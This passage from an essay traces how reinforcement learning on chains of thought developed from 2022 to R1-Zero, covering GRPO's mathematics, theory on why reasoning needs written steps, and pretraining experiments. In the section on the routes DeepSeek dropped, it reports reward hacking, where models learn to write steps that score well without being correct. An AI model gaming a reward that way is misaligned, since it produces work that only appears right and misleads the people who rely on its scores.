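Uesato and colleagues were mainly interested in how often a model reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The model that had learned from final answers made a mistake in the reasoning in 19.8 percent of its correct answers, against 11.4 percent for the model that had imitated human solutions. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day and 12 in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Human raters often disagreed about such mistakes, so the percentages are rough. Such mistakes still matter to anyone who wants to use a model for teaching or to check its reasoning for safety.

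A learned reward model seemed to solve this problem and also raise accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues used one to choose the solutions for training, instead of simply checking the answers, single-answer accuracy rose from 63.6 to 68.5 percent and mistakes in the reasoning fell. In the best comparison available in late 2022, learned rewards did better than the simple check that R1-Zero would later use.

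OpenAI invested heavily in the same direction. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) describes a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution instead of only the answer. OpenAI hired people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions for the training data, according to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*. The base model was GPT-4 before any training to follow instructions. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions gave the correct answer on 78.2 percent of MATH problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an advantage of about 8 percent over a verifier trained on final answers.

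In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the scores only to choose among its attempts. The team had one of the strongest base models of the time and final answers that a program could check, but it published a study of how to choose solutions and left RL for later work. This describes only what the team published, not what OpenAI was trying in private.

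Other groups then looked for ways to avoid the cost of human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to stop a solution after some step, sample several continuations from there and count how many reach the correct answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, step 4 is probably a mistake. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that built training sets this way: Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM, MiPS and ReST-MCTS. All four relied on an automatic check of the final answer, which could have been used directly as the reward.

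The other popular idea was Monte Carlo tree search, after its success in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top Go player in 2016. In October 2023, DeepMind's chief scientist Shane Legg told an interviewer that "to do really creative problem-solving, you need to start searching". A few weeks later, the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's rumoured Q* project combined a language model with tree search, and probably with RL as well. The guess was reasonable on the published evidence, because tree search had produced superhuman game players, whereas RL on plain chains of thought had only matched training on human solutions in Uesato and colleagues' experiments.

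### Small models in 2024

Three papers from 2024 came closer to the eventual recipe. In January, *ReFT*, by Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, briefly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter code model on worked solutions, then applied PPO, the standard RL algorithm, with a reward for correct answers. In February, *DeepSeekMath*, by Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm that R1-Zero later used. Its 7-billion-parameter model had been trained on an extra 120 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text, and the reward still came from a learned model. In November, two months after o1, the Allen Institute for AI released *Tülu 3*, which trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models using PPO and a simple check of the answer. Lambert, who worked on it, thinks its main advance was preserving the model's general abilities.

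| Work | Parameters (billions) | Reward | Update | GSM8K before RL | GSM8K after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | 6 | Final answer | Expert iteration | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70 | Final answer | Expert iteration | 45.7 | 63.6 |
| ReFT | 7 | Final answer | PPO | 44 | 53 |
| DeepSeekMath | 7 | Learned model | GRPO | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| Tülu 3 | 8 | Final answer | PPO | 84.3 | 87.6 |

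The last two models had little left to gain on GSM8K, so their small improvements there mean little. MATH is a better test because both models had plenty of room to improve on it. DeepSeekMath's model went from 46.8 to 51.7 percent and Tülu 3's from 42.0 to 43.7. These gains were useful, but nobody would have predicted from them a jump from 15.6 to over 70 percent on a much harder exam.

All three teams had first fine-tuned their models on worked solutions. In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek argued that this can hold a model back, because people who write solutions tend to leave out their checks and second thoughts, and a model that imitates them learns to omit them too. This may be part of the explanation, but so may the small models and fairly short answers of 2024, and these papers do not separate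 the effects of the three.

### How GRPO updates a model

DeepSeek's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the RL term for the model in training. One update works as follows.

First, the training program takes a question $q$ and samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from the current model. For R1-Zero, $G$ was 16. A check then gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Next, the program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

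$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

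The size of the advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A correct answer has a large effect on training when most of the 16 answers to a question are wrong. But when all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

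Finally, the program adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_i\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new parameters divided by its probability when the program sampled it, so it starts at 1. The clipping limits how much any one answer can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a right answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, so raising its probability by more than 20 percent brings no further benefit. $D_i$ estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400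 updates, so the model could change a lot over a long run.

Unlike STaR, which discarded wrong answers, GRPO makes them less probable. PPO does this too, but it normally needs a second network, the value model, to judge whether an answer is better than expected. The value model is about as large as the main one and predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because a model may write something wrong and correct it a page later, which makes the first half of an answer a poor guide to how it will end. GRPO avoids the problem by using the group's average reward instead of a prediction. GRPO was probably more a convenience than a precondition, since carefully tuned PPO performed almost as well in DeepSeek's own comparison.

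### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 reported many results but said very little about the method. OpenAI stated that it had used large-scale RL to teach the model to think productively in its chain of thought, and that the model had learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one was failing. OpenAI did not name the base model, the algorithm or the source of the rewards. It published a few complete chains of thought as samples but hid the model's chains of thought from its users.

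Other labs learned from OpenAI's o1 that RL on chains of thought could work extremely well and that the chains should be long, but not whether OpenAI had used process rewards or tree search. The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper listed both among the approaches that other researchers had tried without matching o1's general reasoning performance.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek published R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025. R1 was the more polished product, but R1-Zero was a cleaner test of RL because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

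The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The prompt contained instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, but no examples or advice on how to reason. Simple programs computed the two equally weighted parts of the reward, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags.

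The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run of 10,400 updates, each on 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The average answer grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favoured length. The model increasingly reviewed its steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one algebra problem that DeepSeek printed, an intermediate version of the model stops after several lines of correct manipulation, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

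The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME comes from this later version. In January 2025, DeepSeek had reported a final score of 71.0 percent. DeepSeek did not explain the difference, but it may come from the length limit, because accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit after 8,200 updates. In the January comparison, R1-Zero was slightly behind o1 on AIME (71.0 against 74.4 percent), slightly ahead on 500 problems from MATH (95.9 against 94.8 percent), and much weaker at competitive programming.

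The claim that R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples is true only of the RL stage. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledged that the pretraining text included much mathematics and code, and therefore a "significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that it did not add these answers deliberately, and that pretraining gave RL plausible solutions to select from. The experiment shows that a base model from late 2024 needed no further demonstrations, but not how much its reasoning depended on text that would have been scarcer in 2022.

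R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read, because they often mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable chains of thought, then alternated between RL and further fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored 79.8 percent on AIME. DeepSeek found that the initial examples improved performance, which qualifies its argument that imitation holds a model back. Examples that include checking and backtracking apparently help, and the harm may come from the tidy solutions in older datasets.

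Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published *Kimi k1.5* at almost the same time, and Lambert dates both reports to January 22. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 percent on the 2024 AIME after RL with long chains of thought. Moonshot also used no tree search, value models or process reward models. Two companies had found much the same simple recipe within about four months of o1, so it evidently wasn't hard to find for a lab that had a strong base model and knew that success was possible. The coincidence is weaker evidence of what either lab could have done in 2023, because both had seen o1 and both had new base models.

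### The two routes that DeepSeek dropped

Some DeepSeek researchers had co-written Math-Shepherd, a 2023 paper on labeling reasoning steps automatically. Early in R1's development, the company tried both process rewards and tree search before settling on the simpler design. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* briefly explains why both methods failed.

Process reward models had three problems. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Most seriously, using these models in RL led to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write steps that score well without being right. Retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman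 and colleagues had used theirs.

Reward hacking may also explain why the evidence from 2022 favoured learned rewards over checking against the known answer. Uesato and colleagues trained for only five rounds, so their model had little opportunity to find flaws in the learned reward, whereas DeepSeek's run used thousands of updates. A learned reward that is accurate on ordinary solutions can fail badly once training has pushed the model towards unusual ones. Checking against the known answer is much harder to exploit, but this advantage shows up only in long runs, and nobody had published one by then.

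DeepSeek tried tree search by having the model divide its answers into parts, so that the search could explore several continuations of each part, guided by a value model. It then trained both models on the solutions the search found. The possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than moves in chess, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each branch point. The model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. DeepSeek also failed to reproduce with text what had made AlphaGo improve, a value model that kept getting better.

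These are one company's failures, and DeepSeek cautioned that they do not prove the approaches unworkable. Its doubts about process rewards have some outside support. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, which would make them poor guides for a model meant to go beyond those problems. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, and *LeanPRM* (2026) tries to make the labels more reliable by deriving them from steps that the proof assistant Lean has checked.

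### What was new in January 2025

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls the use of pure reinforcement learning DeepSeek's major innovation. Lambert thinks developers mostly changed how much of each kind of training they did. The dates of R1-Zero's components mostly support Lambert's view.

| Ingredient of R1-Zero | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Reward from an automatic check | Polu and Sutskever, September 2020 |
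| Training on a model's own correct chains of thought | Zelikman and colleagues, March 2022 |
| Many random samples per question, from a base model | Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 |
| Updates that also make wrong answers less probable | PPO (2017), with ReFT applying it to chains of thought in January 2024 |
| Comparison with the group's average reward | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 |
| No worked solutions, even in the prompt | None among these works |
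| Thousands of updates on very long answers | Possibly o1, but OpenAI published no details |

The first three ingredients are the core of the method, and all of them had been published by the end of 2022. R1-Zero's contribution was partly to remove human solutions, the learned reward and the value model. Removing them required no new technology, though it did require some confidence that the base model could manage without them.

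The other addition was the long run. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 samples on each of 7,100 problems in each of five rounds, about 3.4 million answers in all, which is not far short of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. But they updated their model on 680,000 answers at a time, so they sampled from an improved model only four times. DeepSeek drew a fresh batch of 8,192 answers every 16 updates, about 650 batches in all, so its model had many more chances to build on what it had just learned. R1-Zero's answers were also far longer, and its questions were hard enough for the extra length to help. The GSM8K problems that Uesato and colleagues used are so short that a model gains little from learning to backtrack.

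The remaining factor is the base model. Lambert reports that several sources consider RL for reasoning viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. This claim is too strong if it rules out any gain with earlier models, because Uesato and colleagues gained 18 points on GSM8K with a model from 2022. But it may well be right about the long, self-correcting chains of thought that made o1 and R1-Zero so much better on competition problems. No attempt before o1 tested this, because none combined a strong base model, hard problems and a long training run.

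## What theory says a model needs first

Whether RL could have worked on an earlier base model is partly a mathematical question. Theorists have studied why writing out steps helps models, how reliable each step has to be, and how often a model must already succeed before RL can improve it. We can apply their results to the scores of old models to estimate when RL could have worked.

### A fixed number of layers

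A transformer, the type of neural network behind every large model in this history, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but the layers run one after another. If it has to answer immediately, it can perform no more consecutive operations on a three-hundred-step problem than on a three-step one.

Suppose five cups hold balls of different colours and the prompt lists a long series of shuffles. The natural way to find the final arrangement is to follow the shuffles in order, but a long enough list needs more consecutive operations than the model's layers provide. If the model writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, it can read the latest one from its own output and only has to apply one shuffle at a time. A row of dots doesn't record the arrangement, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that dots didn't help.

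Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a limit of this kind for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving simultaneous linear equations. Both tasks used arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number was a single token. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it writes out its working, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length. In their experiments, small transformers that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks.

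The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that for a prompt of $n$ tokens, a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ adds little. When the number is proportional to $n$, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the cups. When it is polynomial in $n$, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

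The limits on direct answers depend on an unproved assumption. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. The assumption is that the cup problem lies outside this class. Most theorists believe this, but *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists proving strong limits on such circuits as a central open problem.

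These theorems explain why a model needs written steps, but not why reasoning gains came in 2022 and 2024 rather than 2020, since they apply equally to GPT-3 and DeepSeek's base model. They also prove only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Written steps can also help with questions that need very little computation. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia that is asked about the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries name the capital and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages connect a country with its capital's climate. The model can do better by first writing that the capital is Paris.

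Call the country $A$, the capital $B$ and the climate $C$. If the country tells us nothing more about the climate once we know the city, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Paris a 95 percent probability of being the capital. It gives an oceanic climate a probability of 90 percent if the capital is Paris and 20 percent if it is another candidate. Reasoning through the capital then gives an oceanic climate a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865. A model that answers directly has seen few texts that link $A$ with $C$, so it falls back on how common oceanic climates are among cities, perhaps 10 percent.

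Prystawski and colleagues proved that this gap exists for a simple chain of variables, then tested it with small GPT-2-style models. They generated artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another, and held out certain pairs so that no training sample contained both variables. When each sample covered a small neighbourhood of related variables, the models made much better estimates for the held-out pairs by going through intermediate variables than by answering directly. When samples covered nearly all the variables, or neighbourhoods of unrelated ones, the intermediate steps helped little. For pairs that appeared together in local samples, direct answers were already almost perfect.

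Training on local text was also efficient. A model that trained on neighbourhoods of variables and reasoned in steps came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that trained on all the variables together and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well.

Encyclopaedias and web pages were organised by topic long before GPT-3, so this condition for useful steps was probably met by 2020. However, the experiments involve simple facts rather than mathematics, and a two-step question about Paris is much simpler than a competition problem.

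### Long solutions need very reliable steps

The toy formula $p^n$, for a solution of $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, becomes much harsher as solutions get longer.

| Accuracy per step | 5-step solution correct | 20-step solution correct | Longest solution with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 692 steps |

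Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets a model solve problems with about ten times as many steps. The formula implies a fairly sharp threshold of model quality for each solution length, rather than a single threshold for all problems. To solve half of all five-step problems, a model needs about 87 percent accuracy per step, and for twenty-step problems it needs nearly 97 percent. A model could therefore become good at grade-school problems years before it could solve many long ones.

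The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that it makes an error in 10 percent of its steps but detects and corrects nine out of ten of those errors. Its effective accuracy per step is then 99 percent, and its success rate on twenty-step problems rises from 12 to 82 percent, the same improvement as from a tenfold cut in the error rate. Teaching a model to check its work is one way RL might make up for a weaker base model, provided the model can detect at least some of its own mistakes.

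### Why RL needs some early successes

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If each of $G$ sampled answers is correct with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixed group is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G,$$

as *DRIFT* (2026) derives. The table gives this chance for R1-Zero's 16 samples and for two larger groups.

| Chance that one answer is correct | 16 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
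|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |

More samples help a lot with questions that the model gets right one time in a hundred. But if it succeeds only one time in ten thousand, it would need about 23,000 samples on a single question for a 90 percent chance of a useful group, meaning one with both right and wrong answers. Using easier questions takes much less compute, since going from 1 to 5 percent success nearly quadruples the share of useful groups without adding samples.

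Questions can also be too easy for RL to improve a model. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers had learned a version of the cup problem perfectly before RL, and RL left them unchanged.

Combining this formula with $p^n$ shows that RL can become workable abruptly. On twenty-step problems, a model with 70 percent accuracy per step solves about one in 1,250, and only 1 percent of its groups of 16 are mixed. At 80 percent accuracy, 17 percent of the groups are mixed, and at 90 percent, 87 percent are. A lab that tried RL on the weakest of these models would have seen almost no improvement and could easily have blamed the algorithm.

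Could a better algorithm have compensated for a weak base model? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that it can help only in part. They compared the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with the probability $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ under the best model that training could reach:

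$$C = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best model gives a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio for that proof is 5,000. Any algorithm in their framework must draw on the order of $C$ samples, unless a strong penalty for drifting keeps the trained model close to the base model. Clever exploration can reduce how many answers someone has to check, but not how many the model has to generate. Checking takes very little computation for mathematics problems with known answers, so reducing the number of checks saves little.

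The proof covers a simplified class of models, comparable to networks in which only the last layer is trained. Foster and colleagues also found a partial way around the limit. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step needs the base model to give a reasonable probability only to each correct next token, rather than to the whole answer. This result gives some theoretical support to the process rewards and tree searches that DeepSeek abandoned, though it doesn't address the practical problems DeepSeek reported.

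### Rare solutions in the training text

A base model's early successes may come from correct, detailed solutions that are already in its pretraining text but are rare. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) made this assumption in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They studied a task in which the model sees a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. For the list +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, a short text contains only the answer, −1, while a long text gives the running products +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. A fraction $q$ of the texts are long.

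A shallow transformer could in principle compute the product directly, so the limit on serial computation doesn't apply here. Learning to do so is difficult, however, because the product alone gives almost no information about how to compute it. In both the theory and the experiments, pretraining produced a model that reproduced the training mixture. It wrote a long, correct solution with probability $q$ and otherwise guessed, with each guess right half the time. When $q$ was below one third, always choosing the most probable next token kept the model's accuracy at chance, even though it had learned to write the long solution.

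RL then works as a filter. STaR trains only on correct outputs, so each round kept all the long solutions but only half the guesses, which doubled the odds of a long solution:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

The share of long solutions rises from 5 percent to 9.5, 17.4, 29.6 and 45.7 percent in successive rounds, passing one third in the fourth. Reaching one third takes nine rounds from a starting share of one in a thousand, and nineteen from one in a million. This is why a short RL run can appear to create an ability suddenly, and why answers grow longer without any reward for length. On real mathematics problems, a blind guess is right much less than half the time, so the filter could be even stronger.

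The experiments support this fairly well. With 50 numbers and $q$ at 25 percent, transformers trained only on next-token prediction were still at chance after about ten million sequences, while RL brought them to 100 percent accuracy within a few rounds. When RL started too early in pretraining, the answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, keeping the worked solutions in only 5 percent of the examples. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on all the solutions, and then above it.

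In these experiments, STaR became unstable when it combined random sampling with a reward for the final answer alone, while GRPO remained stable. Tsilivis and colleagues attributed STaR's instability partly to its lack of negative rewards. This may help explain why Zelikman and colleagues had trouble with random sampling in 2022. A different algorithm might have served them better, even if it couldn't have made GPT-J much stronger.

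The number of RL rounds grows only logarithmically as worked solutions become rarer. If these solutions became ten times as common in pretraining text between 2020 and 2024, RL would have needed three or four fewer rounds. But the model has to learn from the rare solutions before RL can amplify them, and the amount of pretraining in the theorem grows as a power of $1/q$. On this account, the later text helped mainly by making base models better at writing long solutions, and much less by shortening RL.

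The proof applies to a linear model, a reward that checks the whole chain, and training text in which every long solution is correct. Real web text contains many bad solutions, and Tsilivis and colleagues left noisy solutions to future work.

### Easier problems first

A base model that fails on hard problems may still succeed on easier ones, and RL on those can then help it solve the hard ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with two separate chains of arrows, such as A→B→C→D and W→X→Y→Z, with the arrows listed in scrambled order. The model starts at one letter and must name the last letter in its chain. Its reward depends only on the final answer.

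If a fixed share of the problems start close to the end, the model learns to follow the arrows in time roughly proportional to the square of the chain's length, and it can then follow long chains as well. If every problem starts far from the end, the model learns essentially nothing, even after exponentially long training. The proof assumes a one-layer model that already has a slight preference for following arrows forwards.

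Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems at difficulty 15 produced 52.9 percent accuracy at that difficulty, while training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15 produced 96.2 percent. A mix that stopped at difficulty 10 still produced 91.6 percent on the harder problems.

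Training problems shouldn't have large gaps in difficulty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved that with a smooth range of difficulties, progress on each level makes the next one learnable, even if no one schedules the problems. With large gaps, performance stalls for long periods and then jumps. They observed both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. A team that gave up during such a stall could not have known that a jump was coming.

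The same approach can work even when the model starts with no successes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), researchers took a graph-search task that their base model never solved and added problems of varied difficulty to the training set. Ordinary RL then succeeded with no change to the algorithm. Another option is to give the model the beginning of a known solution and let it finish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses this method to make problems learnable that otherwise would not be.

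*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that ordering examples by difficulty did not consistently improve results on artificial logic problems. This fits the theorems, which require easy problems to be present but not to come first. It also suggests that the lack of a clever schedule is unlikely to be what held back reasoning gains.

The problems needed for such a mixture existed by October 2021, when GSM8K was released with easier problems than those in MATH. The full solutions in MATH could also have provided the beginnings.

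### Applying the formulas to models from 2022

A rough calculation shows how close the models of 2022 were. Suppose a typical GSM8K problem takes five steps. A twenty-step problem with equally easy steps is then like four GSM8K problems in a row, so a model's chance of solving it is its GSM8K accuracy to the fourth power.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Implied accuracy on 20 easy steps | Mixed groups with 16 samples |
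|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, before RL | 45.7% | 4.4% | 51% |
| The same model after expert iteration | 63.6% | 16.4% | 94% |

The percentages in the last column are probably too high, because real problems vary in difficulty and a model succeeds mostly on the easy ones. Even so, the first two models differ enough that RL on long problems would have been nearly hopeless with LaMDA but plausible with the model Uesato and colleagues used in November 2022. Their RL on short problems would also have made long ones much easier to learn, by the mechanism Huang and colleagues describe.

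But some steps in competition problems need a theorem or a trick that the model may never produce. Huang and colleagues built their model so that it carried out every single step perfectly and only had to learn, through RL, how to put the steps together. Easier problems can therefore lower the barrier that comes from length, but these proofs don't show that they can supply missing skills. A base model from late 2022 could probably have learned much longer elementary reasoning through RL. No theorem can settle whether it could have reached o1's level on AIME, because that depends on how much of the necessary mathematics it already had.

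## Controlled experiments on what pretraining must supply

A team that pretrains its own model knows what text went into it and can change that text, repeat the same RL and measure the effect. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with models of a few billion parameters or fewer, and others added text to small released models before RL. They found that RL can begin to work after surprisingly little pretraining if the text contains enough relevant mathematics, and that extra parameters are a poor substitute for that text. But much of the text that helped was generated by models that did not exist in 2022.

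### How early in pretraining RL works

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied GRPO to each. The questions resembled those in GSM8K, and the reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting. The model saw no worked solutions during RL.

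After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent. A common rule of thumb for a model of this size is about 20 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as the usual approach of fine-tuning on worked solutions and then applying RL.

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had reached only 10.7 percent with GPT-J, a model six times larger. The comparison favors the newer work, which used a better algorithm, about 80,000 training questions instead of 7,500, and a pretraining mix that was 20 percent high-quality mathematics. Still, it suggests that GPT-J's size was not the main obstacle.

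The early success depended on the random seed. According to the blog post on the project's first version, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the team ran RL with four seeds on the earliest copies and reported the best run. Other runs did not improve the model at all. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad run earned almost identical rewards on the training questions, but the bad run's reward on held-out questions reached only 10 percent, all of it from the formatting bonus. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens, but before that point a single failed run was weak evidence that RL could not improve the model.

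More sampling did not make up for weak pretraining. Bansal and colleagues simulated a weak starting point by training on questions that a model answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. With 64 samples per question instead of 5, the model learned more from each question, but it reached about the same final accuracy and used more computation.

The experiment is also relevant to DeepSeek's argument that imitating worked solutions can hold a model back. RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from the base model, but after fine-tuning on one solution per question, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. However, fine-tuning alone on about 23 good solutions per question beat both RL setups on pass@32.

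On the harder MATH problems, RL gave gains of 5 to 10 percent and never caught up with fine-tuning.

RL that works early may still be a poor use of computation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the trade-off with chess, where human games are plentiful and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved roughly followed

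$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the computation spent on RL, with $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the score at $C_{\text{ref}}$, and the second gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation.

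Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99, and models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. When the total training budget was small, the best split used nearly all of it for pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew.

Chess differs greatly from mathematics in English, and the chess models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model, saving 14 copies at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mostly mathematical text. As in chess, longer pretraining led to faster improvement during RL and a higher score after it.

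DeepSeek's base model was trained on about 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3. Nobody has tested in this way whether the pattern holds for models that large. If it does, the same RL would have improved GPT-3 more slowly, so an early attempt at RL could have worked but looked unimpressive.

### How much prior exposure is enough

The total number of pretraining tokens can be misleading if few of them concern the skill that RL is meant to improve. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) looked for the smallest useful amount of such data. They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems, so they could put the same calculation into different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

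Researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. One setting appeared in problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, while the other appeared only in problems with two operations. The researchers varied how common these two-operation problems were, then ran the same RL on each model, using an equal mix of both settings at all lengths.

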